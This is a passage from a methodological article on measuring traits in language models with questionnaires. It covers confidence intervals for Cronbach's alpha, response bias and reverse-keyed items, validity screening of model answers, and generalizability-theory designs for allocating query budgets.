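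For 25 models and ten items, the degrees of freedom are 24 and 216, and the two percentiles are about 1.71 and 0.505. With an alpha of 0.53, or 0.526 before rounding, the limits are

lower limit = 1 − 0.474 × 1.71 = 0.19

upper limit = 1 − 0.474 × 0.505 = 0.76

The scale could be almost useless, or its alpha could be above the usual cutoff. With 100 respondents, the interval would still run from 0.37 to 0.65. The interval's width is proportional to 1 − α, so small panels estimate very high alphas much more precisely. If Contreras's 25 models were independent, the lowest of the five alphas in that study, 0.93, would have an interval of about 0.88 to 0.96. With 25 respondents, a ten-item scale needs a sample alpha of at least 0.82 for the lower limit to be above 0.70.

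The interval assumes that answers are normally distributed and that items are parallel, meaning they have equal loadings and equal error variances. Answers on a five-point scale are not normal, and weak scales rarely have parallel items. Padilla (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the coefficient alpha difference from two independent samples (groups)*, notes that the interval is valid only when the items are parallel, and reviews the alternatives. One, by Bonett and Wright, is based on the logarithm of 1 − α and can use the items' actual variances and covariances. In the example, where the items are parallel, it gives an interval of 0.15 to 0.76, so the choice of method matters less than the number of models.

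Another option is the bootstrap, which draws respondents at random from the sample with replacement, recalculates alpha each time, and takes the interval from the spread of the results. It works without parallel items but needs many respondents. In simulations of the difference between two groups' alphas on scales of five or more items, Padilla found that the simplest version performed acceptably only when both groups had at least 200 members. No method can make up for a panel of 25, and all these intervals are too narrow if some of the models are related. A bootstrap can partly account for this by drawing whole model families instead of single models.

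### What to do about a weak scale

Dropping bad items improves reliability when a scale has a few good ones. Suppose two of ten standardised items load 0.8 on the factor and the other eight load zero. The sum of all ten has a reliability of 0.23, while the sum of the two good items has 0.78. However, the shorter scale is also narrower. If both remaining items concern investments, the score is no longer a good measure of caution in general.

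Researchers can rewrite an item that fails because respondents cannot apply it. Dregger and colleagues rewrote all the assertiveness items for their third experiment, but still left the facet out of the final questionnaire. They also abandoned extraversion as a separate dimension, keeping positive energy under agreeableness. They suggest that the idea itself fits chatbots badly, because chatbots seldom start a conversation and users do not want them to have an agenda of their own. When rewritten items also fail, dropping the scale is often the right decision, and the result is worth publishing.

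The same experiment included a short Big Five inventory written for people, and its five alphas ranged from 0.25 to 0.53. Dregger and colleagues sensibly did not correlate these scores with those from their own questionnaire, since a correlation near zero would have been impossible to interpret.

Adding items is a straightforward way to raise alpha when the existing items are weak but sound. With a mean inter-item correlation of 0.10, a scale needs 21 items to reach an alpha of 0.70 and 81 to reach 0.90. The assertiveness facet has an alpha of 0.22, so by the Spearman-Brown formula it would need more than eight times as many items to reach 0.70. When a scale falls that far short, it is better to check whether its items belong together at all.

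The easiest way to raise alpha is to choose respondents who differ more. In Kocielnik and colleagues' data, the same extraversion questions had a mean alpha of 0.24 when the respondents were one model under varied settings, and 0.86 when they were the same model playing different personas. Part of the gap came from GPT-4o Mini, which gave almost the same answers under every setting, so the items had little variation to share and alpha was close to zero. Without that model, the mean across settings was 0.63 according to the researchers' table, although their text gives 0.50. The alpha of 0.86 is useful only for claims about the personas.

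Estimating alpha on the same data used to choose the items inflates it. Suppose 25 models answer 61 items completely at random, and a researcher takes one item as a guide and keeps the ten others that correlate most strongly with it. With 25 respondents, correlations between unrelated items scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.20, so the best ten out of 60 will correlate roughly 0.30 with the guide. They will therefore correlate about 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 with one another, and their alpha will be around 0.5, although the true value is zero.

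The remedy is to select items on one set of respondents and estimate alpha on another. Contreras selected items using half of the runs and recalculated alpha on the other half. The values for the five factors were almost unchanged, at 0.931 to 0.972, which rules out inflation from random variation between runs. But both halves contain the same 25 models, and each model's scores hardly changed between runs (correlations of at least 0.965), so the second half nearly duplicated the first. An item selected because of some peculiarity of these 25 models would look just as good in both halves.

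A panel of 25 models is too small to split in two, since an alpha from 12 models would have a very wide confidence interval. The researcher can instead repeat the item selection, leaving out one developer's models each time, and check whether this keeps the same items. A stronger test is to fix the items now and give them to models released over the following year.

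## Separating the trait from a habit of answering

A habit of agreeing with every statement, or of choosing the higher number, can make a model's answers as consistent as a trait would. If all the items on a scale are forward-keyed, the trait and the habit both raise every answer, and no calculation on those answers can separate them. On a reverse-keyed item, the trait lowers the raw answer while the habit still raises it. Meyer and colleagues used this difference to estimate how much of the variation between models comes from the trait and how much from the habit.

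### Estimating the trait and the bias

Meyer and colleagues describe a respondent's raw answer to an item, before any recoding, as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + e

Here m is the midpoint of the rating scale, θ is the respondent's trait level, b is the response bias and e is noise. The key k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. On a scale from 1 to 5 the midpoint is 3, so

forward-keyed item: x = θ + b + e

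reverse-keyed item: x = 6 − θ + b + e

The noise largely averages out over many items. If F is the mean raw answer to the forward-keyed items and R the mean raw answer to the reverse-keyed ones, then F − R = 2θ − 6, which no longer contains the bias, and F + R = 6 + 2b, which no longer contains the trait. Rearranging gives

trait estimate = 3 + (F − R) / 2

bias estimate = (F + R) / 2 − 3

Suppose a model has raw means of 4.0 on the forward-keyed items and 3.6 on the reverse-keyed items. Its trait estimate is 3 + 0.2 = 3.2, and its bias estimate is 3.8 − 3 = 0.8. A researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would report 4.0, which is above the midpoint of 3. One who used only the reverse-keyed items would recode 3.6 and report 2.4, which is below the midpoint.

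On a balanced scale, which has equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the ordinary sum score is already correct, since the average of 4.0 and 2.4 is 3.2. On an unbalanced scale, some of the bias remains. If p is the share of reverse-keyed items, the expected score is θ + (1 − 2p)b. With seven forward-keyed items and three reverse-keyed ones, the same model would score 3.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 3.52.

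These estimates assume that the bias is equally strong on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. *Measuring single constructs by single items*, a study of a very short personality inventory, calls this improbable. If the bias were 1.0 on forward-keyed items and 0.6 on reverse-keyed ones, the trait estimate would be too high by half the difference, or 0.2. Balanced keying also does not correct the score for a tendency to give flattering answers. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, linked this tendency to the main difference between 50 models.

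The ends of the rating scale can also distort the trait estimate. A model with a trait level of 4.0 and a bias of 1.5 would have to answer 5.5 to a forward-keyed item, but the highest permitted answer is 5. Its answers to reverse-keyed items would average 3.5, which becomes 2.5 after reverse scoring, so its trait estimate would be 3.75 instead of 4.0. A model that answers 5 to everything gets a trait estimate of 3.0 whatever its trait level, so researchers should report the bias estimate next to the trait score.

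### Results from 56 models and 29 instruments

The 300-item personality questionnaire that Meyer and colleagues used is nearly balanced, with between 40 and 60 per cent of each scale's items reverse-keyed. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means will have low reverse means, and the two will correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation will be positive. When the noise is negligible and the trait and the bias are unrelated, the correlation r between the two means is

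r = [var(b) − var(θ)] / [var(b) + var(θ)]

and the bias accounts for a share (1 + r) / 2 of the combined variance. The correlations had opposite signs in models and people for all five traits:

| Trait | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

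For neuroticism, the bias share is (1 + 0.68) / 2 = 84 per cent in models and (1 − 0.82) / 2 = 9 per cent in people. Across the five traits, it ranges from 81 to 90 per cent in models and 9 to 16 per cent in people.

Meyer and colleagues then added 24 instruments from a set of risk-preference measures that 1,507 people had completed earlier. Some were questionnaires and others were tasks, such as choosing between two lotteries. Labeling the risky lottery A in some problems and B in others is equivalent to reverse keying. A model that always chooses B then appears risk-seeking in some problems and risk-averse in others.

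Across all 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated −0.95 with the mean inter-item correlation after recoding for models, and −0.41 for people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers had a mean inter-item correlation of 0.61 and alphas of 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the mean correlation was close to zero. Alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one of the behavioural tasks, so using tasks with actual choices did not avoid the problem.

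Forward-only and reverse-only scores also gave different profiles of the same model. The average absolute bias across instruments ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 in individual models, with a mean of 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open-weight ones. The average person had a bias of only 0.09, but this comparison somewhat overstates the difference between models and people, because averaging thousands of people cancels out opposite tendencies to agree and disagree, while each model was scored alone.

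### How far the finding extends

Five of the 56 models answered every personality item with the same number. Without them, the forward-reverse correlations drop but remain positive, between +0.55 and +0.74. Meyer and colleagues also repeated the comparison across instruments under ten prompting conditions, which varied whether the model could see earlier items, whether the researchers read the answer from generated text or from the model's probabilities, and whether the options appeared in the usual order. The correlation with the share of reverse-keyed items stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 and was nearly the same for small and large models.

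More capable models had less bias, though the evidence is mixed. Among the open-weight models, which had 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, bias fell slightly with size, but not significantly for any trait. The ten proprietary models had as much bias as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as much on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues tested them in April and May 2026, so later models may well have less bias.

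The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the panel includes different sizes of the same model as separate respondents and many of the 29 instruments are subscales of the same questionnaires. Meyer and colleagues tested each model in its default state at temperature zero. They did not study models without post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) or personas.

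The 81 to 90 per cent figure also describes differences between models. If every model were equally agreeable, agreeableness would add nothing to the variance between them, so bias could account for a high share of that variance even though every model had the trait. Meyer and colleagues found that trait estimates clustered near the midpoint, which is evidence against a strong disposition common to all models. But a strong bias can also push the estimates towards the midpoint, as with the model that always answers 5.

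Some differences between models remain after researchers remove the bias. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate over 100,000 words on 14 properties, such as arousal and morality, five times each. The repeated ratings let the researchers separate what the models agreed on, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, its deviations on particular words, and noise. The word-specific deviations made up 16.9 per cent of the variance on average, from 4.8 per cent for how pleasant a word is to 34.0 per cent for its association with gender. A model's deviations on one property were easier to predict from its own deviations on the other properties than from those of other models. This shows that models have stable peculiarities, but rating particular words unusually does not amount to a trait like caution.

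### The direction of the bias

Psychologists usually worry about acquiescence, the tendency to agree, but language models can be biased in either direction. Meyer and colleagues found that some models tended to agree and others to disagree. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models, including current reasoning models, strongly favour "yes" and others "no". A researcher therefore can't correct for the bias by subtracting the same constant from every model's scores.

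Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts, wording each question in several ways. When Braun neutrally asked GPT-4o to choose between two labels, it chose the second for 1,265 of 3,394 English questions. When Braun asked whether the first label was correct, GPT-4o answered "no", which is equivalent to choosing the second label, 2,145 times. Braun also asked "Do you disagree...?", so that "no" supported the first label, and concluded that models favour "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

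The published counts fit a tendency to reject the suggested label better than a preference for the word "no". GPT-4o had chosen the first label 2,129 times, so a consistent model would have answered "no" to the "disagree" question 2,129 times. GPT-4o did so only 1,476 times, and the other four models also said "no" less often than their earlier choices implied.

Reverse-keyed items cancel both a habit of rejecting statements and a habit of choosing low numbers. The researcher also needs to reverse the answer options to find out which habit a model has. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the options for half of the items as an easy substitute for writing reverse-keyed ones, though they did not test this. Reversing the options could cancel a preference for a number or a position, but not a tendency to agree with statements.

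### Why alpha can be zero on a useful scale

Suppose a set of models answers ten items, and the variance is 0.1 for the trait, 0.9 for the bias and 1 for the noise in each answer. If all ten are forward-keyed, each item has a variance of 2.0 and each pair of items has a covariance of 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0. The correlation between items is therefore 0.50, and alpha is 10 × 0.50 / (1 + 9 × 0.50) = 0.91, even though the trait accounts for only 9 per cent of the variance of the score.

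Now suppose five of the items are reverse-keyed. After recoding, the bias raises scores on the forward-keyed items and lowers scores on the reverse-keyed ones. The 20 pairs with the same keying each have a covariance of 1.0, and the 25 pairs with opposite keying each have a covariance of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The covariances sum to 20 × 1.0 − 25 × 0.8 = 0, so alpha is zero.

However, this scale measures the trait much better than the first one. The bias cancels in the sum, and the mean of the ten recoded answers has a variance of 0.1 from the trait and 1/10 = 0.1 from the noise. The reliability of the trait score is therefore 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.50. Alpha misses this because it is calculated from the separate items, which still contain the bias. In this example, each additional reverse-keyed item, up to five, lowers alpha and improves the score:

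| Reverse-keyed items out of ten | Alpha | Share of score variance due to the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

A researcher who chose among these scales by alpha would pick the worst one. On a balanced scale of k items, alpha is zero when the bias variance is k − 1 times the trait variance, and negative when the bias variance is larger than that. With a trait variance of 0.05 and a bias variance of 0.95, alpha would be −0.37 and the reliability of the trait score would be 0.33.

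Researchers can cancel the bias before calculating alpha by pairing each forward-keyed item with a reverse-keyed one and averaging the two answers after recoding. In the example, each of the five pair scores has a variance of 0.1 + 1/2 = 0.6, and any two have a covariance of 0.1, so their correlation is 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.167. Alpha over the pairs is therefore 5 × 0.167 / (1 + 4 × 0.167) = 0.50, which is the correct reliability.

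With real data, the result depends on which items the researcher pairs, so it is best to average over many random pairings. If a scale has unequal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the researcher can use larger groups instead of pairs. For example, the neuroticism scale's 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items divide into three groups, each with 11 forward-keyed and 9 reverse-keyed items, and the half-difference formula gives a trait estimate for each group.

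Near-zero alpha on a balanced scale therefore does not by itself show that no trait is present. Meyer and colleagues have strong evidence that bias produces the high alphas of one-directional scales, but their claim that reliability vanishes on balanced scales is too strong. In their decomposition, the trait accounts for 10 to 19 per cent of the variance, and a long scale can detect small differences. With the variances from the example and 60 balanced items, the mean correlation between items would be only 0.04, but alpha would be 0.73 and the reliability of the trait score would be 0.86. An alpha close to zero over balanced pairs would be much better evidence that the models do not differ in the trait.

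The same thing happens on a smaller scale with people. Fong, Ho and Lam (2010), in *Evaluation of internal reliability in the presence of inconsistent responses*, studied a health survey of about 33,000 adolescents in Hong Kong. The survey's mental health scale, with one forward-keyed and one reverse-keyed item, had an alpha of 0.33. They estimated that the alpha could be as high as 0.66 after allowing for a plausible number of students who answered at random or gave the same answer throughout. They also showed that random answers can raise alpha when most other answers are near one end of the scale, because the random respondents then differ from everyone else on all the items.

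### Whether the wording is to blame

Reverse-keyed items can lower consistency for reasons unrelated to a habit of agreeing. Respondents may overlook a "not" or be confused by it. Van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013), in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, advise against reversing items, partly because doing so often produces two factors where the researcher expected one. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a set of guidelines for test developers, accepts that reversed items control acquiescence but recommends using them sparingly.

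*Examining the Effect of Reverse Worded Items on the Factor Structure* (Zhang, Noor and Savalei, 2016) measured the effect in people by randomly assigning 1,266 students to four versions of an 18-item questionnaire about enjoyment of thinking. Alpha was 0.88 for the original, which has nine positive and nine reversed items, 0.95 when all the items were positive, and 0.94 when all were reversed using opposites, such as "boring" for "fun". It was 0.91 for the fourth version, in which half the items were reversed with opposites and half with negations. A habit of agreeing would affect all the items in that version in the same direction, so the drop from 0.94 to 0.91 probably comes from the wording, which was sometimes awkward.

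Elek, Cígler and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items*, point out that answers that seem contradictory can be logical. A person of average height will disagree with both "I am tall" and "I am short", and agree with both "I am not tall" and "I am not short". The formulas above would wrongly give this person a negative bias for the first pair and a positive bias for the second. Elek and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is mostly theoretical, but it also applies to language models. A model might reject both "I like to go to parties" and "I avoid crowds" because it does neither.

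Wording cannot explain most of what Meyer and colleagues found, though. When people answered the same items, their scores on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items had strongly negative correlations. When the researchers dropped the reverse-keyed items that contained negation, the models' correlations changed by no more than 0.08. The height example can explain why a model rejects both statements of a pair, but not why it agrees with both "I worry a lot" and "I am always calm".

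For language models, then, the benefits of reverse-keyed items outweigh the drawbacks. The items should preferably use a natural opposite instead of "not", and the researcher should check that disagreeing with one statement implies agreeing with the other. Elek and colleagues give another reason to keep reverse-keyed items: a scale with items at only one end cannot distinguish a respondent at the opposite end from one in the middle.

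### Adding a bias factor to the model

A factor model can also separate the bias from the trait. The random intercept model, which *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* applies to a four-item questionnaire, adds a second factor that affects every raw answer equally:

x = μ + λf + b + e

Here μ is the average answer to the item, and the loading λ is positive for forward-keyed items and negative for reverse-keyed ones. Every item has the same loading on the bias b, which is uncorrelated with the trait factor f. Unlike the half-difference formula, this model allows some items to measure the trait better than others, and some to attract more agreement from everyone. Aichholzer (2014), in *Random intercept EFA of personality scales*, found that adding a bias factor like b improved the fit for two Big Five questionnaires and made the five traits easier to recognise.

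Item-level models need the extra factor for acquiescence even when the scale is balanced. In *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2*, every scale had equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so the scale scores already controlled for acquiescence. The item-level models still fitted much better with an acquiescence factor. In the ten-item example, omega calculated from the trait loadings of a model with this factor would be 0.50, the same as alpha over balanced pairs.

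The method does not work on a scale with only forward-keyed items. In the example, each pair of such items has a covariance of 1.0, and a factor model that attributes 0.1 of it to the trait and 0.9 to the bias fits exactly as well as one that reverses those shares. A panel of 56 language models is also small for fitting a factor model to 60 items, so balanced pairs will often be more practical.

A good fit does not prove that the second factor is a habit of agreeing. Elek and colleagues argue that it just captures whatever the trait factor doesn't explain, including logical answers like those of the person of average height. Factors can also appear when there is no trait to measure. In *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, Arias, Ponce and colleagues (2020) asked people whether they could change their level of "gavagai", a meaningless word. The answers formed two clear factors, one for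 the items stating that gavagai could change and one for those stating that it couldn't, with loadings of around 0.85 to 0.90.

### Screening for inconsistent answers

Before interpreting a person's questionnaire scores, clinical psychologists check whether the person answered consistently. The MMPI, the long clinical questionnaire used in *MindShift*, has two scales for this. True Response Inconsistency (TRIN) uses pairs of items with opposite content and compares how often the respondent answers "true" to both items with how often they answer "false" to both. Variable Response Inconsistency (VRIN) detects random answering by counting contradictory answers to pairs of items with similar or opposite content. According to Fong and colleagues, TRIN needs at least 23 pairs and VRIN at least 50, which makes them impractical for short questionnaires.

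Psychologists express both results as T-scores, which have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in the reference group. A common cutoff is 80, three standard deviations above the average. *Evaluation of the Executive Functioning and Psychological Adjustment of Child-to-Parent Offenders*, for example, excluded participants at or above 80 on either scale.

*MindShift* applied the checks to language models. Falcon-7B Instruct answered "true" to 96 per cent of the items and failed TRIN. Alpha began to fall at VRIN scores of about 60, and models scoring above 80 had unreliable scales. The researchers took this as a sign that the checks work, but the evidence is weak because contradictory answers to similar items both raise VRIN and lower the correlations used to calculate alpha. The study also standardised its scores against other language models instead of people, so a cutoff of 80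 may not mean what it does in a clinic.

Falcon scored 62 on cynicism, 64 on antisocial practices and 63 on competitive, impatient behaviour. On these scales, answering "true" to almost any item raises the score. It scored 38 and 36 on the Lie and Defensiveness scales, where almost every item raises the score when the answer is "false". A model that answers "true" to nearly everything would produce this pattern without being cynical. *MindShift* excluded Falcon from its validity analysis but later suggested that instruction tuning might have amplified the model's traits.

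*Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) adapted clinical validity scales to a different kind of self-report. After answering a question, each of 20 models chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer and whether to bet on being correct. Four models failed the checks. In the other 16, the decision to keep an answer correlated 0.18 on average with whether the answer was correct. The study's version of TRIN, which Cacioli calls a proxy, is the share of a model's responses that match its most common one. It uses no opposed pairs, so a very accurate model that rightly keeps almost every answer will also score high.

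The checks detect only extreme cases. Cacioli tried them on eight simulated respondents, and one that kept 80 per cent of its answers at random passed. A pass therefore doesn't show that the answers depend on the content of the items. Simulated respondents would also be useful for trait questionnaires, because they show which habits a check can detect before anyone uses it on real models. 12 of the 20 models had inconsistent validity results when the probe came before the answer instead of after it. Researchers should therefore screen each model on the questionnaire they plan to score.

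When a questionnaire has no validity scales of its own, researchers can use general indices. *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles* uses several, including the longest run of identical answers and the agreement between answers to odd-numbered and even-numbered items. Runs of identical answers mean little if the model sees each item in a new conversation, because the order of the items is then arbitrary. It is more useful to look at how often the model gives its most common answer, along with the bias estimate from balanced items.

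### What to do when a model fails

When a respondent fails the check, the clinical rule is to leave the rest of the profile uninterpreted. *Differentiating Functional Cognitive Disorder from Early Neurodegeneration* followed this rule with patients who appeared to have answered at random or given mostly the same response. The rule also suits language models, so Falcon should have no cynicism score rather than a high one with a warning. Failing the check does not show how a model behaves elsewhere, since a model that answers "true" to every questionnaire item may still be careful when carrying out a task.

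Before excluding a model, the researcher should look for a technical fault, such as swapped answer labels or a recoding error. One of the four models that failed Cacioli's checks, DeepSeek-R1, had a correlation of −0.80 between keeping an answer and being correct. Random answering would give a correlation near zero, so this model's responses were highly informative, but in the wrong direction. If the researcher finds no fault, another answer format may work, as long as every model in the comparison gets the same one.

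In a study of many models, the researcher should set the cutoff before looking at the trait scores, list the models that failed, and report the results with and without them. Excluding models changes the population, so if most of the small models fail, the results without them apply mainly to large ones. Exclusion also doesn't correct the milder bias of the models that pass. Removing the five models with constant answers from Meyer and colleagues' panel only reduced the correlation for neuroticism from +0.68 to +0.59, so the remaining 51 still needed balanced items.

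## Finding where the inconsistency comes from and spending calls on it

A model that passes the consistency checks may still score 3.1 on a caution scale with one set of instructions and 3.6 with another. Alpha does not separate these sources of error, so a researcher cannot use it to decide whether to add items, vary the instructions or repeat the questionnaire. With generalizability theory, which Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, the researcher can estimate how much each source contributes to the variance of the answers, and then predict how reliable the scores would be under a different design.

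### Splitting the variance of the answers

In this theory, a facet is a set of similar conditions under which a measurement could be made. A questionnaire for language models has at least four facets: items, wordings, option orders and runs. "Wording" means the text that surrounds every item, such as the instructions. A paraphrase belongs to only one item, so its effect counts as part of the residual below.

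The researcher begins with a pilot in which every respondent answers every item under every condition. Analysis of variance then splits the variance of the answers into components:

| Component | Example | Disturbs a ranking of models? | Disturbs a model's place on the scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent | Some models are more cautious than others | No, this is the signal | No, this is the signal |
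| Item | Every model agrees with one item | No | Yes |
| Wording | One set of instructions raises every model's answers | No | Yes |
| Option order | Every model favours the option listed first | No | Yes |
| Respondent by item | One model is unusually cautious about medical advice | Yes | Yes |
| Respondent by wording | One set of instructions raises only one model's answers | Yes | Yes |
| Respondent by option order | Only one model favours the option listed first | Yes | Yes |
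| Residual | Chance differences between runs, and more complex interactions | Yes | Yes |

Suppose 20 models answer ten items in four wordings, once each. For each source, analysis of variance produces a mean square, a measure of variation that also includes some variation from other sources. Say the mean squares are 6.7 for respondents, 1.7 for respondent by item, 1.5 for respondent by wording and 0.5 for the residual. Brennan (2025), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, a primer that first appeared in 1992, gives formulas that remove the overlap:

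respondent by item = (1.7 − 0.5) / 4 wordings = 0.30

respondent by wording = (1.5 − 0.5) / 10 items = 0.10

respondent = (6.7 − 1.7 − 1.5 + 0.5) / 40 answers = 0.10

The residual is 0.50 and the respondent component is only 0.10, out of a total of 1.00, so a single answer contains little information about how the models differ in general.

On a balanced scale, the researcher should first average opposite-keyed items in pairs, as when calculating alpha, and treat each pair as one item.

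### Ranking models and placing one on the scale

If a set of instructions raises every model's answers by 0.3 points, the ranking of the models stays the same. A claim that one of them scores above 3.0 may become false. Brennan calls the error that affects rankings relative error, and the error that affects a respondent's place on the scale absolute error. With I items, W wordings and R runs of each combination, the variances are

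relative error = (respondent by item) / I + (respondent by wording) / W + residual / (I × W × R)

absolute error = relative error + item / I + wording / W + (item by wording) / (I × W)

The generalizability coefficient, which corresponds to ordinary reliability, is the respondent variance divided by the sum of the respondent variance and the relative error variance. The index of dependability replaces relative error variance with absolute error variance. In Brennan's invented example, students write three essays and two raters mark each one. The generalizability coefficient is 0.74. The index of dependability is lower, at 0.68, mainly because some essay topics are harder than others.

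A buyer choosing the more cautious of two models needs only the generalizability coefficient, provided both models received the same probes. A buyer who requires a score of at least 3.0 needs the index of dependability or, better, the absolute standard error.

### How to spend 200 calls

With the components from the pilot, a researcher can compare designs before paying for them. Each of these uses 200 calls per model:

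| Items | Wordings | Runs | Relative error variance | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 0.030 + 0.100 + 0.0025 = 0.1325 | 0.43 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 0.0015 + 0.100 + 0.0025 = 0.1040 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.030 + 0.010 + 0.0025 = 0.0425 | 0.70 |
| 40 | 5 | 1 | 0.0075 + 0.020 + 0.0025 = 0.0300 | 0.77 |
| 25 | 8 | 1 | 0.012 + 0.0125 + 0.0025 = 0.0270 | 0.79 |

The residual is the largest component, but it contributes the same 0.0025 to every design because every design averages it over 200 answers. The designs differ in how well they average out the models' reactions to particular items and wordings. With one run of each combination, the best ratio of items to wordings equals the ratio of their components, here 0.30 to 0.10, or about three times as many items as wordings. In practice, good items are harder to write than good instructions, so a researcher with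 ten sound items should use them with 20 wordings rather than add weaker items.

Not every item needs to appear in every wording. Suppose the researcher writes 20 wordings, presents each of 40 items in five of them, and uses each wording with ten items. This still takes 200 calls, but the relative error falls to 0.0075 + 0.005 + 0.0025 = 0.015 and the coefficient rises to 0.87. Every model must receive the same combinations of items and wordings, or general differences between the wordings will also affect the ranking.

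Option order is easier to deal with because a rating scale has only two sensible orders, ascending and descending. Presenting half of each item's probes in each order cancels most of the effect without requiring extra calls.

To place a model on the scale, the researcher also needs the variance components for items and wordings. If these are 0.20 and 0.05, with no interaction between them, the absolute error variance is 0.2025 for ten items in one wording (a standard error of 0.45 points) and 0.045 for 40 items in five wordings (0.21 points).

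These projections treat the whole residual as chance variation between runs, but some of it may be a model's stable reaction to a particular item in a particular wording. If that accounts for 0.30 of the 0.50, the coefficient for the 20-run design drops from 0.43 to 0.38, while those for the one-run designs stay the same. Running each combination twice in the pilot would separate the two parts. The projections also rely on estimated variance components. With 20 models, the respondent variance of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.055, so the true coefficients could be much higher or lower. The ranking of the designs is more certain because it depends only on the error components.

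### Why more runs leave the wording error untouched

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies the same theory to systems in which language models answer test questions or judge text. The framework, called total evaluation error, describes each output with a mixed model:

output = overall mean + item + wording + temperature + model + two-way interactions + remaining error + run noise

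The model is "mixed" because it treats some effects as random and others as fixed. Items and wordings are random because researchers want conclusions that also hold for other items and wordings they could have used. Temperature and the choice of language model are fixed because researchers usually choose them deliberately. To project the variance of an average result, Messing divides each variance component by the number of conditions the design averages over for that component. Adding runs therefore reduces only the run noise. With a single wording, the wording variance stays at its full size however often the researcher repeats the test.

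The caution scale shows the same pattern. With ten items in one wording, the coefficient is 0.36 for one run and 0.43 for 20 runs, and it would still be 0.43 with unlimited runs.

A researcher who looked only at the repeated runs would be treating the ten items and the wording as fixed, and would get a much higher coefficient. Huebner, Skar and Huang explain in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* that fixing a facet moves its interaction with the respondent from the error to the true score. The true-score variance becomes 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.23, the only error variance left is 0.0025, and the coefficient is 0.23 / 0.2325 = 0.99. This is correct for a claim about how models answer those ten items in that wording, but the correct figure for a claim about caution in general is 0.43.

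In two of Messing's applications, safety classification and the annotation of political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent smaller than the corrected ones. Neither application used a trait scale, so these percentages do not carry over to questionnaires. The sources of error may differ too. In the safety application, the choice of the model that judged the answers accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance, and the wording for less than 0.5 per cent.

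More data can make the usual intervals less trustworthy. When Messing compared models' judgements of chatbot replies, 95 per cent intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the target only 78 per cent of the time with 2,000 comparisons, because they had narrowed around the result for that judge and wording. The projections seem to be fairly reliable for finding the right remedy. In simulations under the framework's standard assumptions, the change they indicated was always the one that would reduce the error most.

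Averaging over wordings cannot remove an error that all the wordings share. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of school lessons and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15 per cent of the error, and combined ratings from several models matched learning less well. Trait scores can have this problem too, for instance if every wording invites a flattering answer.

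### How far questionnaire answers shift

Early studies showed that the scores are inconsistent. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, gave ChatGPT a 300-item personality questionnaire with instructions from three published studies. Its openness score was 4.48, 3.32 or 2.57, depending on the instructions. They also reversed the answer scales, and 29 of 30 comparisons between prompts showed significant differences for ChatGPT.

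However, ChatGPT's neuroticism score fell along with openness, from 4.27 to 3.20 to 2.52, and so did its scores on the other three traits. This looks more like a changing preference for certain options than a changing personality. The researchers may have averaged the answers without recoding the reverse-keyed items. With one of the reversed scales, Llama 2 13B scored exactly 4.0 on neuroticism with no variation over 60 items, which is hard to explain if the researchers had recoded those items. Balanced scoring might have removed much of the shift.

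Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, put 693 questions to 17 models. Adding a space after a colon reduced Falcon-7B's share of usable answers from 100 per cent to zero. When the researchers swapped the two answer options, most models still gave the same answer more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random answering. But when the researchers reversed the meaning of the question, ten of 15 models changed their answers accordingly about as often as chance would predict, or less often.

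The largest study of this kind is *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the PERSIST testing framework. The researchers tested 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters, plus two Claude models in the reasoning experiment only. The models gave over two million responses to a 44-item Big Five inventory, a 27-item questionnaire about manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness, and versions of both adapted for language models. The researchers shuffled the questions into 250 orders and paraphrased each question in 100 ways.

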